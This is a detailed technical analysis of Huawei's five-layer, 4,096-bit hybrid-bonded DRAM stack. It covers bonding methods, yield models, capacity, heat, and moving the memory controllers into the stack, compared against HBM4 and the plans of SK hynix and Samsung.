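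### Microbumps by comparison

In today's HBM, manufacturers join the layers by melting the solder microbumps between them, then fill the remaining space with resin. Microbumps have historically been around 40 micrometres apart, and HBM4 brings them closer to 10, about the limit for solder, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. ASE, a Taiwanese contract chip packager, writes in Chip Scale Review that it is still moving from 40 micrometres towards 20. For logic chips, Intel already ships hybrid bonding with connections 9 micrometres apart, and TSMC offers 6. In May 2026, the Belgian research centre imec and EV Group showed two wafers with connections 0.2 micrometres apart.

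The solder also adds height to the stack. At a pitch of 40 micrometres, it leaves a gap of tens of micrometres between chips, Damnang writes, while hybrid bonding leaves practically none. Smaller bumps leave smaller gaps, but these are harder to fill with resin.

Vikas Gupta of ASE told Semiconductor Engineering that hybrid bonding uses an order of magnitude less energy per bit than current microbumps. ASE has a large microbump business, which makes his claim more believable. But the figure probably describes the joint alone, and a memory read also uses energy in the DRAM cells, along the TSVs and on the way to the processor. If the joints accounted for a tenth of the total energy, making them ten times as efficient would cut the total by only 9%.

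Molten solder is soft enough to make up for slight misalignment and uneven surfaces, a big practical advantage. Packaging companies also already have the equipment for soldering and can buy the materials from many suppliers. Hybrid bonding needs conditions closer to those of a chip factory, and ASE's Calvin Lee writes that its dependence on particular tools and recipes makes it harder to find a second supplier.

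### Bonding tested chips instead of whole wafers

Wafer-on-wafer bonding is quick and precise because one alignment serves every chip on the wafer. But the chips on all the wafers have to be the same size, so if one of Huawei's five layers is a logic chip, it has to have the same footprint as the DRAM, even if its circuits need less space. The factory also can't leave out chips that don't work, so a bad chip on one wafer ends up bonded to good chips from the others and ruins the whole stack.

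The alternative is chip-on-wafer bonding, in which the manufacturer tests the chips, cuts them apart and places only the good ones. Testing matters more in taller stacks because every added layer is another chance to include a bad chip. Huawei's stack has only five layers, but SK hynix and Samsung plan for 16 or more and have therefore worked on placing tested chips.

A probe used to test chips before bonding can scratch the copper pads or leave particles on them. Pax Wang of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer UMC told Semiconductor Engineering that UMC polishes the surface again after the test. Sawing the wafer into chips then creates more particles, and the factory has to clean and activate each chip separately.

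Placing chips one by one is also slow. The bonding machines that Tom's Hardware describes place about 1,600 to 2,000 chips an hour. If a wafer has room for 500 stacks, 16 layers require 8,000 placements, or four to five hours on one machine. Wafer-on-wafer bonding would need 16 bonds for the same stacks. Chip-by-chip machines also become less precise as they work faster. The finest pitch for chip-on-wafer bonding at a major packaging conference in May 2026 was 1 micrometre, five times the pitch imec achieved with whole wafers.

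Lee and colleagues at Samsung have tried to combine the two methods. They place tested chips on a carrier wafer, fill the gaps between them with insulator, and polish the surface flat. They then add a layer of wiring with precisely positioned new pads, which corrects for small errors in placing the chips. The carrier can then go through wafer-on-wafer bonding like any other wafer. The team reached a pitch of 2 micrometres with less than 0.2 micrometres of misalignment, and test circuits with 100,000 connections in series had no breaks. They joined only two wafers, and they mention HBM only as a possible later use.

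Another compromise is to hybrid-bond DRAM chips in pairs and then stack the pairs with microbumps, an approach Hamed Gholami Derami of the materials company Brewer Science described to Semiconductor Engineering. This would eliminate about half the solder joints without hybrid-bonding the whole stack.

### Why HBM4 kept its solder

The industry once expected HBM4 to be the first HBM with hybrid bonding, because 16 layers with solder between them would not fit under JEDEC's height limit. JEDEC then raised the limit from 720 to 775 micrometres. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) dates the change to the HBM4 standard of April 2025. The same outlet's overview of hybrid bonding dates it to January 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a standard published nine months earlier.

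If 16 DRAM layers and a base die were each 35 micrometres thick, the silicon would take up 17 × 35 = 595 micrometres. The old height limit of 720 micrometres would leave 125 for the 16 joints, or about 8 each. The new limit of 775, which is 55 micrometres higher, would leave 180, or about 11 each. Without solder, 775 micrometres would hold 22 pieces of silicon, five more than in this example.

The 775-micrometre limit comes from the standard thickness of a logic wafer, Jaesik Lee, who heads package engineering at SK hynix America, explained at the Hot Chips conference. Manufacturers grind the memory and the processor to a common height before they attach the cooling plate, and a taller stack would stick out above the processor. *Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade* (Zafar, 2026) cites Korean press reports that JEDEC is considering raising the limit to between 825 and 900 micrometres,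 and up to 1,000 for HBM5.

None of this puts much pressure on Huawei. Five layers would measure only 500 micrometres if each were 100 micrometres thick, and custom memory doesn't have to follow JEDEC's limit. Huawei therefore probably has different reasons for using hybrid bonding than the Korean makers do, more likely to do with the number of connections, energy or heat.

### What SK hynix and Samsung plan

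SK hynix has built a 12-layer stack with hybrid bonding and verified that it works. Kim Jong-hoon, a technical leader at the company, said it was still raising the yield to a level suitable for mass production and would not disclose the figure (Zafar, in *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack*). Until then, SK hynix is keeping its solder process, in which it stacks all the chips, melts the solder in one go and fills the gaps with resin. According to Tom's Hardware, industry sources claimed in March 2026 that the company had ordered its first production hybrid bonding system, for about 20 billion won ($15 million). SK hynix can learn the process with one system but would need more to supply Nvidia.

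At Hot Chips on 23 August, Jaesik Lee said that SK hynix did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, so HBM5 is the earliest generation that could use it. Kim Ji-hoon, a senior director at SK hynix America, said at another event in September that the company would adopt it only if it achieved a yield of 90 to 98% and a working life of three to five years, according to *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (김, 2026), a report in the Korean business daily 헤럴드경제. Chiang writes that difficulties with process control and cost could delay adoption beyond HBM5.

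Samsung has been more eager in public. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) reports that Samsung committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4 in May 2025 but then kept thermocompression bonding, which joins the solder with heat and pressure. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Samsung promoted its "hybrid copper bonding" as a way to reach 16 or more layers and reduce thermal resistance by over 20%, as StorageNewsletter reported. Digital Citizen's *Samsung Reportedly Delays Mass Production of Hybrid Bonding HBM Until 2029* reports that Samsung will install its first equipment at its Pyeongtaek factory by the end of 2026 and start large-scale production in 2029 or 2030.

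These dates have slipped quickly. In an article from the summer of 2026, Lau still expected hybrid-bonded HBM from Samsung and SK hynix in 2026 or 2027. Samsung also has a longer-term plan, zHBM, that relies more on wafer-on-wafer bonding, the method named in the title of Huawei's paper, but has given no date for it, according to IO+'s *How Samsung is laying the foundation for the next generation AI*.

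### Whether hybrid bonding is worth its cost yet

The case against hybrid bonding is mostly about price. Semiconductor Engineering reports that current solder techniques work down to a pitch of about 10 micrometres, the pitch HBM4 uses. A manufacturer that switched now would have to buy new equipment, accept lower yields and compete with cheaper stacks that meet the same standard. Demand for very tall stacks has also weakened. Nvidia had planned to use 12-layer HBM4E in its Rubin Ultra processor, but 김 cites TrendForce reports that the company is considering lower specifications, including 8-layer stacks. One source in Zafar's July report said discussions about 16-layer stacks were inactive.

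Lau is enthusiastic about hybrid bonding and proposes 13 new uses for it, but writes that few studies have tested how reliable the joints are under repeated heating, shock or moisture, and that nobody has established how much misalignment or how many voids a joint can survive. SK hynix's demand for a three-to-five-year life therefore looks reasonable, since a failed joint deep inside a stack can't be repaired.

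Supporters of hybrid bonding answer that solder connections can shrink only so far. Wernicke and Dielacher expect hybrid bonding to become the dominant way to connect advanced chips, though their company sells the machines for it, just as ASE earns money from microbumps. More neutral evidence is that the Korean makers are still spending on the technology after postponing it. According to Zafar's report, manufacturers will have to use hybrid bonding by HBM5E because of the growing number of connections, regardless of stack height. Semiconductor Engineering puts the change one generation earlier, at HBM5, which is expected to match the width of Huawei's design.

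The economic argument for waiting to adopt hybrid bonding assumes that customers can buy a soldered stack instead, but US export restrictions prevent Huawei from doing so. Huawei can accept a more expensive process if the alternative is slower memory or too little of it. Its five-layer stack also has far fewer joints to get right than an SK hynix stack would have with 16 or 20 layers, although Huawei cannot remove bad chips before bonding.

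## What five layers mean for yield, capacity and heat

The "5-Layer" in Huawei's title could mean five layers of DRAM, or four of DRAM and one of logic. The press coverage doesn't settle which. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) refers to "five-layer wafer stacking" without identifying the layers.

Memory makers usually count only the DRAM, so a "12-high" HBM stack has 12 DRAM layers and a base die underneath. Huawei's five layers may instead include one for the memory controllers, because the title uses the number to describe the bonding, which suggests that it counts wafers. Under the usual convention, the stack would have five DRAM layers and a sixth piece of silicon. Jia, Ling and colleagues (2026) write in *Tri-Stack-PIM* that factories can fit only a low density of logic on a chip made with a DRAM process, which would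 be a good reason to give the controllers their own layer.

The channel count is also weak evidence for four DRAM layers, since 64 divides evenly by four but not by five. Existing HBM already groups layers in fours. SK hynix described a 16-layer stack at Hot Chips in which four layers at a time serve 16 channels, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

*Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (2026) describes a design with four DRAM chips hybrid-bonded to one logic chip. The five layers could also be three of DRAM and two of logic, since Jia and colleagues put the controllers and the arithmetic circuits on separate chips. Four DRAM layers and one logic layer still seems the most likely arrangement. Each DRAM layer would then have to supply 1,024 of the 4,096 data connections, as many as a whole HBM3E stack has.

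### How yield falls with each layer

When a factory bonds whole wafers, a stack works only if all five of its chips work and all four bonds between them hold. Call the share of working chips on each wafer y, and the share of stacks in which a given bond succeeds b. If failures are independent of one another, the probabilities multiply, and the yield of the finished stacks is

Y = y⁵ × b⁴.

Huawei has published neither number, so the figures here are invented. With y = 0.9 and b = 0.98,

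Y = 0.590 × 0.922 = 0.54,

so 54% of the stacks work. With y = 0.8, only 30% do. The layers matter more than the bonds in this example: perfect bonds would raise the 54% to 59%, while perfect layers would raise it to 92%.

If the factory tests the chips first and stacks only good ones, y drops out of the formula and 92% of the stacks work. The factory still has to throw away the bad chips, so a fairer comparison is how many chips it must make for each working stack:

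| Layer yield (y) | Working stacks, whole wafers | Chips made per working stack, whole wafers | Chips made per working stack, tested chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30% | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.90 | 54% | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.95 | 71% | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 88% | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The table assumes that both methods bond equally well, which favors tested chips, because sawing and handling them leaves more particles. If c is the bond yield for tested chips, the two methods use the same amount of silicon when c = y × b. At y = 0.9 and b = 0.98, the break-even c is 0.88, so placing tested chips would save silicon even if one bond in nine failed, though it would take more machine time and testing. At y = 0.99 the saving almost disappears, which is why Damnang writes that wafer-on-wafer bonding works best for small chips with high yields.

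The formula also shows why a company that bonds whole wafers would want a short stack. With the same y = 0.9 and b = 0.98, a stack of twelve DRAM layers and a base die would yield 20%.

The formula overstates the loss in one respect, because bad chips are more common near the edge of a wafer and so tend to land on top of one another. If the bad tenth of the chips were in the same places on all five wafers, 10% of the stacks would be bad rather than 41%. A factory can increase this overlap by testing its wafers before bonding and combining those with similar patterns of bad chips.

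### What determines the bond yield

*CATCH* (2025), a model for estimating the cost of chips assembled from several pieces, splits bond yield into three parts: the chance that every connection joins, the chance that the chip is properly aligned, and the chance that the surface has no particles on it. For the particles it uses a formula that reduces to

1 ÷ (1 + particles per unit of area × bonded area).

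Chen and Gupta (2025), in *YAP+*, take 0.1 particles per square centimetre as a typical density for hybrid bonding. For a chip of one square centimetre, about the size of an HBM layer, the formula gives a yield of 91% per bond. Four bonds would give 68%, before any other losses. At a tenth of that density, the yield would be 99% per bond and 96% for all four. Their more detailed model also gives about 99% per bond at the lower density. The invented 98% therefore assumes a cleaner process than the typical one.

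Particles do more damage to whole wafers than to single chips. As contact between two wafers spreads outwards from the centre, a particle leaves a gap a few hundred micrometres wide, followed by a tail of smaller gaps that points towards the edge. Chen and Gupta put the average tail length at a few millimetres, enough to cross a large part of an HBM chip. Single chips rarely get such tails because they are much smaller than a wafer.

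The four bonds are also unlikely to have the same yield. *Wafer-to-Wafer Bonding Fabrication Process-Induced Wafer Warpage* reports that a single wafer with a DRAM layer bowed by 70 micrometres, and that bonding tripled the bow. In the study's simulation, a stack of four wafers bowed seven times as much as the single wafer, or about 490 micrometres. A bowed wafer is harder to align, so Huawei's last bond probably has the lowest yield.

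### Spare parts

A DRAM chip can work with some defective cells because its maker builds in spare rows and columns, tests the chip, and permanently redirects the addresses of bad rows to good ones. Suppose a DRAM layer has one small defect on average, scattered at random. Then 37% of layers and fewer than 1% of five-layer stacks would have no defects. If each layer had enough spares to repair three defects, 98% of layers and 91% of stacks would work, ignoring bonding failures. The y in the formula should therefore be the yield after repair.

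Spare rows can't fix a short circuit in the power supply or a fault in the circuits that control a whole bank. Grinding and heating can also create new bad cells, so the factory has to keep some spares for repairs after bonding. *Review of Bumpless Build Cube (BBCube)* (Ohba, Sakui and colleagues, 2022) proposes sharing spares between layers, for example by adding a whole extra layer or replacing a bad bank with one above or below it. If Huawei did this, its five DRAM layers could provide only four layers' worth of usable capacity.

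Spare connections between the layers are less straightforward. Sharing a few spares among a group of connections keeps the number of spares down, but Chen and Gupta found that one spare for every 20 connections did not help against particles. The gap under a particle is typically over 100 times as wide as the distance between connections, so it breaks the spare as well. Giving each connection its own duplicate did help when the duplicate was far enough away, more than about 400 micrometres for whole wafers, though the longer detour can slow the signal. Duplicates also help against pads that polishing has left too low, regardless of distance.

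Grouping the essential connections in the middle of the chip, as HBM does, also raised the yield in Chen and Gupta's model. For whole wafers, the yield with respect to particles was over 3% higher than with the same connections around the edge.

Huawei could also switch off channels that don't work. If each of the 64 channels worked with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, all 64 would work in 53% of stacks and at least 62 would work in 97%. If Huawei designed its processor to need only 62, nearly twice as many stacks would be usable, with about 3% less bandwidth and capacity. Huawei can choose this number because it designs the processor too, while Samsung and SK hynix sell to customers who expect the full standard interface. The benefit would be smaller in practice, since a gap several millimetres long could disable several neighbouring channels at once.

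### Published yields

Very few companies publish yields for stacks of bonded DRAM, and SK hynix has kept its figure secret. TrendForce's *PSMC Joins Intel, SAIMEMORY to Demo 9-Layer Via-in-One Architecture* (2026) describes a nine-layer memory that Intel, the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC and the SoftBank subsidiary SAIMEMORY made from custom DRAM wafers. This memory is the closest design to Huawei's, but the claims about it concern the energy needed to move data, not yield.

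*3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) cites a three-layer prototype chip from 2009 with a yield of up to 60% and adds that later work did better. At 60%, if the losses were spread evenly, each layer, including its share of the bonding, would have yielded about 84%, and a five-layer chip about 43%.

The 56.1% yield that SK hynix reported for "5-layer" 3D DRAM in 2024 does not indicate the yield of Huawei's process, although it is very close to the 54% in the example above. TrendForce's *SK Hynix's 5-layer 3D DRAM Yield Reportedly Hits 56.1%* (2024) explains that about 561 of roughly 1,000 devices on a single test wafer worked. SK hynix built those five layers of memory cells on top of one another on one wafer, without stacking finished DRAM wafers.

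### Capacity

A DRAM layer in current HBM typically stores 24 gigabits, or 3 gigabytes. At that density, Huawei's stack would hold 12 GB with four DRAM layers or 15 GB with five. Samsung's 12-layer HBM4 holds 36 GB, according to Mujtaba in *Next ISSCC Conference All Set For February 2026*. With 32-gigabit layers, the density of the DDR5 chip that CXMT will present at ISSCC 2027, Huawei's stack would hold 16 or 20 GB. Huawei would need twelve 12 GB stacks to match the 144 GB that 王 gives for the faster of the Ascend 950 memories.

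These estimates may be too high, because the vertical connections and the circuits for 16 channels take up room on each layer. An earlier Chinese design gave up much more capacity for bandwidth than HBM3 does. *A True Process-Heterogeneous Stacked Embedded DRAM Structure* (Wang, Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes DRAM joined to logic by hybrid bonding, with 4,096 data connections, the same number as in Huawei's design. Each connection carried 0.266 Gb/s, for a total of 136 GB/s, and the memory stored 4 gigabits. That is 34 GB/s for every gigabit stored, against 4.7 for the HBM3 in the paper's comparison.

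Huawei could make the chips larger. The four-plus-one design in *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* has 20 GB on each DRAM chip, 80 GB in all, over a logic chip with at least 768 square millimetres of circuits. SK hynix's HBM4 measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres, or about 141 square millimetres. Large chips are expensive when a factory bonds whole wafers. If defects fall at random and nothing is repaired, doubling the area squares both y and b, and therefore the yield of the stack. In the example, capacity would double from 12 GB to 24 GB, but yield would fall from 54% to 30%.

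Another option is to build five-layer blocks, cut them apart, test them and stack the good ones. Three blocks with four DRAM layers each would hold 36 GB, the same as the 12-layer HBM4. A bad block would waste five layers of silicon but would not ruin the other two. The joints between blocks could be ordinary solder. However, each block might carry its own logic layer, and connections for the upper blocks would have to pass through the lower ones.

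If Huawei uses a single block, the memory will have a low capacity for its speed. At 4 Gb/s per connection, it would match the HBM4 standard's 2,048 GB/s but hold only 12 GB, a third as much as a 36 GB stack. A processor could read all 12 GB in about 6 milliseconds, compared with 18 for the larger stack.

This suits decode if the model fits. A model with 70 GB of weights needs six 12 GB stacks or two 36 GB stacks. At 2,048 GB/s per stack, six stacks could deliver all the weights about 176 times per second, and two stacks about 59 times. But six stacks need three times as much room around the processor, and either option leaves only 2 GB for users' conversations. The 12 GB stack is better suited to small models, or to large ones spread over many processors. It could also hold the most frequently used data while cheaper memory holds the rest. It would be a poor choice for long conversations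 with many users at once, where capacity runs out before bandwidth does.

### Heat

Most of the heat in a memory stack leaves through the top, where the cooling plate is, so heat from the lower layers has to cross every joint above them. The temperature difference across a joint is the power flowing through it multiplied by its thermal resistance. Solder joints have high thermal resistance because the resin between the microbumps conducts heat poorly.

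Samsung says hybrid bonding lowers thermal resistance by more than 20%, and SK hynix claims 35%, according to Digital Citizen's *SK Hynix Details Next Generation HBM Packaging With Hybrid Bonding*. Samsung's baseline is thermocompression, while SK hynix's is its own solder process. ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips lists higher thermal resistance as a weakness of that solder process, so there is more to gain from replacing it. If the top of a stack were 20°C cooler than the bottom, a 20% cut would reduce the difference to 16°C and a 35% cut to 13°C.

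A short stack helps at least as much. Take five layers that each produce a fifth of the total power P, with joints of thermal resistance r. The lowest joint carries the heat of one layer, the next that of two, and so on, so the temperature difference across the joints is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × P/5 × r = 2Pr.

With the same total power P and the same thermal resistance r at each joint, the temperature rise across the joints is 6Pr for 13 layers, three times the rise for five. A five-layer stack can also use thicker silicon, which spreads heat sideways and evens out hot spots.

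Hybrid bonding may also reduce the amount of heat generated. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) puts the energy of reading DRAM bonded directly to logic at 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, 77 to 83% less than for HBM. At 2,048 GB/s, this would be 11 to 14 watts. *Processor Memory Integration* (Wittig, 2026), a set of slides from AMD's research division, gives about 0.2 picojoules per bit for a hybrid-bonded connection and 3.5 for HBM beside a processor. Huawei would get savings on this scale only if its stack sat directly on the processor. If the data still had to travel sideways to a neighbouring chip, that transfer would use about as much energy as before.

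The logic layer, however, makes cooling harder. In an ordinary HBM stack, the base die is furthest from the cooling plate, so its heat passes through all the DRAM. SK hynix is developing a cooling structure for the hot spot around the PHY, which it says could cut thermal resistance by more than 30%. Moving memory controllers into the stack adds another heat source in the same place.

DRAM is sensitive to this because its cells lose charge faster when hot. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) uses the conventional rule that the memory must refresh every cell within 64 milliseconds below 85°C, and that this time halves with every further 10°C. The processor cannot use the memory while it refreshes. If refreshing took 4% of the memory's time at 85°C, it would take 8% at 95°C and 16% at 105°C. Refreshing also uses power, which heats the stack further. *Tasa* (2025), a design for DRAM stacked on logic, sets stricter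 limits of 32 milliseconds up to 85°C and 16 milliseconds up to 95°C, and its processor slows down above 85°C.

Four DRAM layers over a logic chip can stay within these limits, at least in simulation. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* calculates a peak below 75°C, even though its logic chip does the arithmetic for a language model as well as controlling the memory. Huawei's logic layer should produce much less heat if it contains only controllers and interface circuits. Huawei could also put the logic at the top of the stack, next to the cooling plate. The DRAM would then be cooler, but the logic's power and all 4,096 data connections would have to pass through the DRAM layers, taking up space that could store data.

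## What changes when the memory controllers move into the stack

In current HBM systems, the memory controllers are on the processor. Yogananda and Li (2026), in *Beyond Host-Side Control*, study which parts of a controller could move into an HBM4 stack. They divide it into five:

- The front end receives requests and translates each address into a channel, bank, row and column.
- Queues and buffers hold the waiting requests and their data.
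- The scheduler keeps track of every bank, chooses the next command and makes sure that it doesn't go out too early.
- The maintenance engine orders refreshes. It also protects against "row hammer", in which opening one row over and over disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows.
- The error correction logic adds check bits to data on the way in and uses them to check the data on the way out.

The scheduler has a large effect on speed. Suppose three reads are waiting for the same bank, and changing rows takes 30 nanoseconds. The first and third reads are for row 5, and the second is for row 9. If the scheduler handles them in order of arrival, the bank changes from row 5 to row 9 and back. If it moves the third read ahead of the second, it saves one change, or 30 nanoseconds.

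DRAM does not signal when it is busy, so the controller has to follow the timing rules. The data come back a fixed time after the read command. The scheduler therefore needs a current record of every bank's state, and the delay on the wires between the controller and the DRAM has to be predictable.

A stack needs many memory controllers. *Toki* (2026) describes a system with eight controllers per stack, each serving two 64-bit groups of connections. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) mentions two options for the older HBM2: one controller per channel or one per half-channel. At those ratios, Huawei's 64 channels would need 64 or 128 controllers.

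### One read by two routes

When a processor core in a standard system needs 32 bytes of a model's weights, the controller on the processor turns the request into DRAM commands. A PHY at the processor's edge sends them across a few millimetres of wiring in the package to a second PHY on the base die.

The base die of a standard stack does little more than pass the controller's commands to the DRAM. *DL-PIM* (2025) lists the die's main parts as the PHY, a central area for the TSVs and some test logic. The data return through both PHYs to the controller, which checks them and passes them to the core.

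With the controller inside the stack, the core's request goes to a small adapter at the processor's edge. The adapter needs no information about banks or rows. It puts the address into a short message and sends it over a die-to-die link, a general-purpose connection between two chips in one package. The controller translates the address, queues and schedules the request, and sends its commands directly up the TSVs. It then checks the data and returns them to the processor in another message.

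| Part of the route | Controllers on the processor | Controllers in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's edge | Memory controllers, HBM PHY | Link adapter, die-to-die PHY |
| Wiring in the package | DRAM commands and data at fixed times | Requests and replies in messages |
| Bottom of the stack | HBM PHY | Die-to-die PHY, memory controllers |
| Bottom of the stack to the DRAM layers | TSVs | TSVs |

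The die-to-die link replaces the two HBM PHYs and the wide interface between them. Messages can arrive at irregular times without breaking the DRAM's timing rules, so the designer can choose the link's width, speed and format.

### Whether 4,096 and 2,048 count the same thing

王 describes Huawei's 4,096 connections as twice the width of HBM4, and TechNode bases its claim about pin density on the same comparison. HBM4's 2,048 connections run between the stack and the processor. If Huawei's controllers are in the stack, its 4,096 connections may run only between the DRAM layers and those controllers, with a different link to the processor that the title doesn't mention. The comparison would then be between the width of a link inside Huawei's stack and the width of HBM4's link to the processor.

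The ordinary meaning of "DQ" supports this, because a DQ runs between the DRAM and its memory controller. *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (2026), a tutorial from the memory interface designer Rambus, also places the DQ circuits in the DRAM's interface. When the controller moves into the stack, the DQs should end there too.

Other designs use similar terms. The hybrid-bonded Chinese memory from 2023 also had 4,096 data connections, which ran between the DRAM and the logic bonded to it. 李 reports that Samsung's custom HBM paper for ISSCC 2027 is about a "3D-DRAM" PHY with direct access to the DRAM layers, so Samsung evidently uses "PHY" for a connection inside a stack.

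If the 4,096 connections are inside the stack, doubling HBM4's 2,048 is less impressive. An HBM4 stack would already have 4,096 internal data lines if it split the data for each connection across two TSVs running at half the speed.

The width would also no longer determine the bandwidth that the processor gets, because the data have to pass through both links:

usable bandwidth = the smaller of (DRAM to controllers) and (stack to processor).

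At 4 Gb/s each, 4,096 internal connections carry 2,048 GB/s. If the link had 512 lines carrying data to the processor at 16 Gb/s each, it would carry 1,024 GB/s, and half of the DRAM's bandwidth would go unused.

There are also good reasons to take the headline comparison at face value. The title describes the whole memory as 4,096-bit, just as engineers usually describe HBM4 as 2,048-bit, and Huawei's team must have known that readers would compare the two. Semiconductor Engineering expects HBM5 to have a 4,096-bit interface, so an external interface that wide would be early but not strange. "With Memory Controllers" could also mean that the paper describes the stack together with controllers on the processor.

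Huawei could also place the stack directly on the processor, where a wide connection is much easier to build. Futurum's *Samsung zHBM Stacks Memory on the GPU* describes Samsung's long-term plan to do this with zHBM, using thousands of connections that run straight down through the bond. If Huawei did the same, all 4,096 connections might reach the processor, but they would be short and vertical, unlike HBM4's wires across the package.

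The 4,096 connections seem more likely to stay inside the stack than to run to the processor. Designers who move the controllers usually also narrow the link to the processor. Marvell uses 1,024 lines, as do Yogananda and Li. Running 4,096 lines to a neighbouring processor would lose much of the benefit of moving the controllers.

A block diagram in the paper would settle whether the 4,096 data lines (DQs) stay inside the stack if it showed which circuits they connect. A separate lane count and speed for a processor link would be strong evidence that the DQs are internal. A pin speed of only 1 or 2 Gb/s would also suggest this, as would an energy near the 0.2 picojoules per bit that AMD's slides give for hybrid-bonded connections. Several thousand data contacts on the underside of the stack would suggest that the DQs leave it.

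### Processor area and edge length

HBM connections leave the processor at its edge, which engineers call the "shoreline". Edge space is limited because the largest chip a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres. In Yogananda and Li's model, the PHY for one HBM4 stack takes up 8 millimetres of edge and extends 2.5 millimetres into the chip.

Yogananda and Li simulated stacks of 4 to 16 DRAM layers with HBM4's timing rules. They replaced the 2,048 connections with a link of 1,024 lines at 32 Gb/s, half of them in each direction, which gives 2,048 GB/s each way. To estimate the size of the controllers, they designed the circuits for an old 45-nanometre process and scaled the results to 14 nanometres. They compared three ways of moving the work into the stack with a standard system:

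| Result per stack | Maintenance moves | Scheduling also moves | Whole controller moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor area saved (mm²) | 0.24 | 15.58 | 16.85 |
| Processor edge saved | 0 | 61% | 61% |
| Area added to the base die (mm²) | 0.24 | 5.85 | 7.06 |
| Added delay (ns) | 0 | 20–23 | 20–23 |
| Hottest DRAM, 16 layers (°C; standard system 85.0) | 85.3 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

Moving the whole controller into the stack cuts the edge length needed from 8 millimetres to about 3.1. With eight stacks, this would free about 135 square millimetres on the processor. The bandwidth stays within about 1% of the standard system's.

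Most of this saving, about 15.1 of the 16.85 square millimetres, comes from replacing the wide PHY with a narrower link. Moving the controller logic saves only 1.8 square millimetres. A designer can narrow the link without moving the controllers, as the SPHBM4 standard does with its 512 connections. In the simulation, a controller that stayed on the processor and sent its commands over the narrow link also kept nearly all of the bandwidth.

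With scheduling in the stack, the link carried 26% less traffic for reads and writes at random addresses, because the commands that open and close rows no longer crossed the package. For long sequential runs, it carried 12.5% more. Language model weights are mostly read in long runs, so Huawei may benefit little from the reduction.

More free edge doesn't necessarily make room for more memory. SK hynix's HBM4 measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres, so at most three stacks fit along a 33-millimetre side, however narrow their links are. The processor could instead use the free edge to connect to other processors. Another option is to connect the base die to more memory behind it, either cheaper laptop-type memory or a second row of HBM, as Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) describe in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*.

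The same account describes Marvell's custom HBM4E, which carries 4.1 TB/s over 1,024 lines at 32 Gb/s, the same bandwidth as 2,048 lines at 16 Gb/s. Marvell says the design cuts the processor area used for HBM by about 60%. The wiring between the chips also shrinks from 6.5 to 1.5 millimetres, and Marvell can run it through a cheaper organic material instead of silicon.

Ahmad and colleagues estimate that HBM circuits occupy about 16% of Nvidia's Rubin processor. Cutting that area by 60% would free a little under 10% of the chip. iTiger's *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates* gives Samsung's estimate that the controllers occupy 5 to 10% of a processor and that using the space for computing cores could raise performance by 10 to 20%. Those two ranges are consistent if cores cover about half the chip, since 5% of the chip would then hold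 10% more cores. However, the additional cores would mainly speed up prefill, because memory would still limit decode.

### Scheduling closer to the DRAM

Yogananda and Li found that moving the controller into the stack gained almost nothing by itself, although a controller there could in principle make better use of the DRAM. Refresh and row-hammer commands took up 0.4% of the command slots in a four-layer stack and 1.63% in a 16-layer stack. Issuing them from the base die raised bandwidth by at most 0.18%, with 16 layers and random traffic. Huawei's stack is short, so it would gain even less.

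Larger gains would require designing the controller and the DRAM together. A standard controller has to work with DRAM from several makers, so the standard's timing limits leave some margin. Huawei could measure its own DRAM and use tighter limits, or refresh cooler layers less often.

Samsung wants to put a small, fast memory on the base die to redirect the addresses of failed cells, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). All the channels could share this memory, while conventional repair depends on the limited spares in each DRAM layer. This would be useful for Huawei, which can't remove bad chips before stacking.

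A controller in the stack can also serve several processor chips. Yogananda and Li simulated two chips sharing one stack. When each had a fixed half of a channel and only one was busy, half the channel was idle. Sharing the whole channel gave up to 1.72 times the throughput. A shared controller on the processor side performed about as well, so the gain came from sharing. But with the controller in the stack, each chip no longer needs its own controller and wide PHY.

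### Delay, power and heat

The extra 20 to 23 nanoseconds are roughly the time for a round trip across the link, at 10 nanoseconds each way. The longer delay doesn't have to reduce bandwidth if the processor sends more requests in advance. At 64 GB/s, an HBM4 channel moves about 1,400 bytes in 22 nanoseconds, so it needs about 44 more 32-byte requests in progress at once. When Yogananda and Li raised the delay to 40 nanoseconds each way, their limit of 128 requests per channel was too low, and sequential bandwidth fell to between 84 and 93% of the standard system's. A short delay affects language models less than many other programs because the weights they will need are known well in advance.

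Moving the controllers into the stack saves power only if the link uses less than 0.45 picojoules for every bit it sends. The study puts the standard HBM interface at 0.9 picojoules per useful bit, and the addresses and headers in the link's messages double its traffic, so the link must send two bits for every useful one. At 2,048 GB/s, the standard interface uses about 15 watts. A link that uses 0.6 picojoules per bit sent would use about 20 watts, and one that uses 0.3 would use about 10.

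Larger reads would lower the overhead per bit of data. A 32-byte read carries about 32 bytes of overhead. If a 128-byte read carried the same amount, the link would send 1.25 bits for every bit of data, and even the 0.6-picojoule link would use less energy than the standard interface. Huawei could choose such large reads because it designs both ends of the link.

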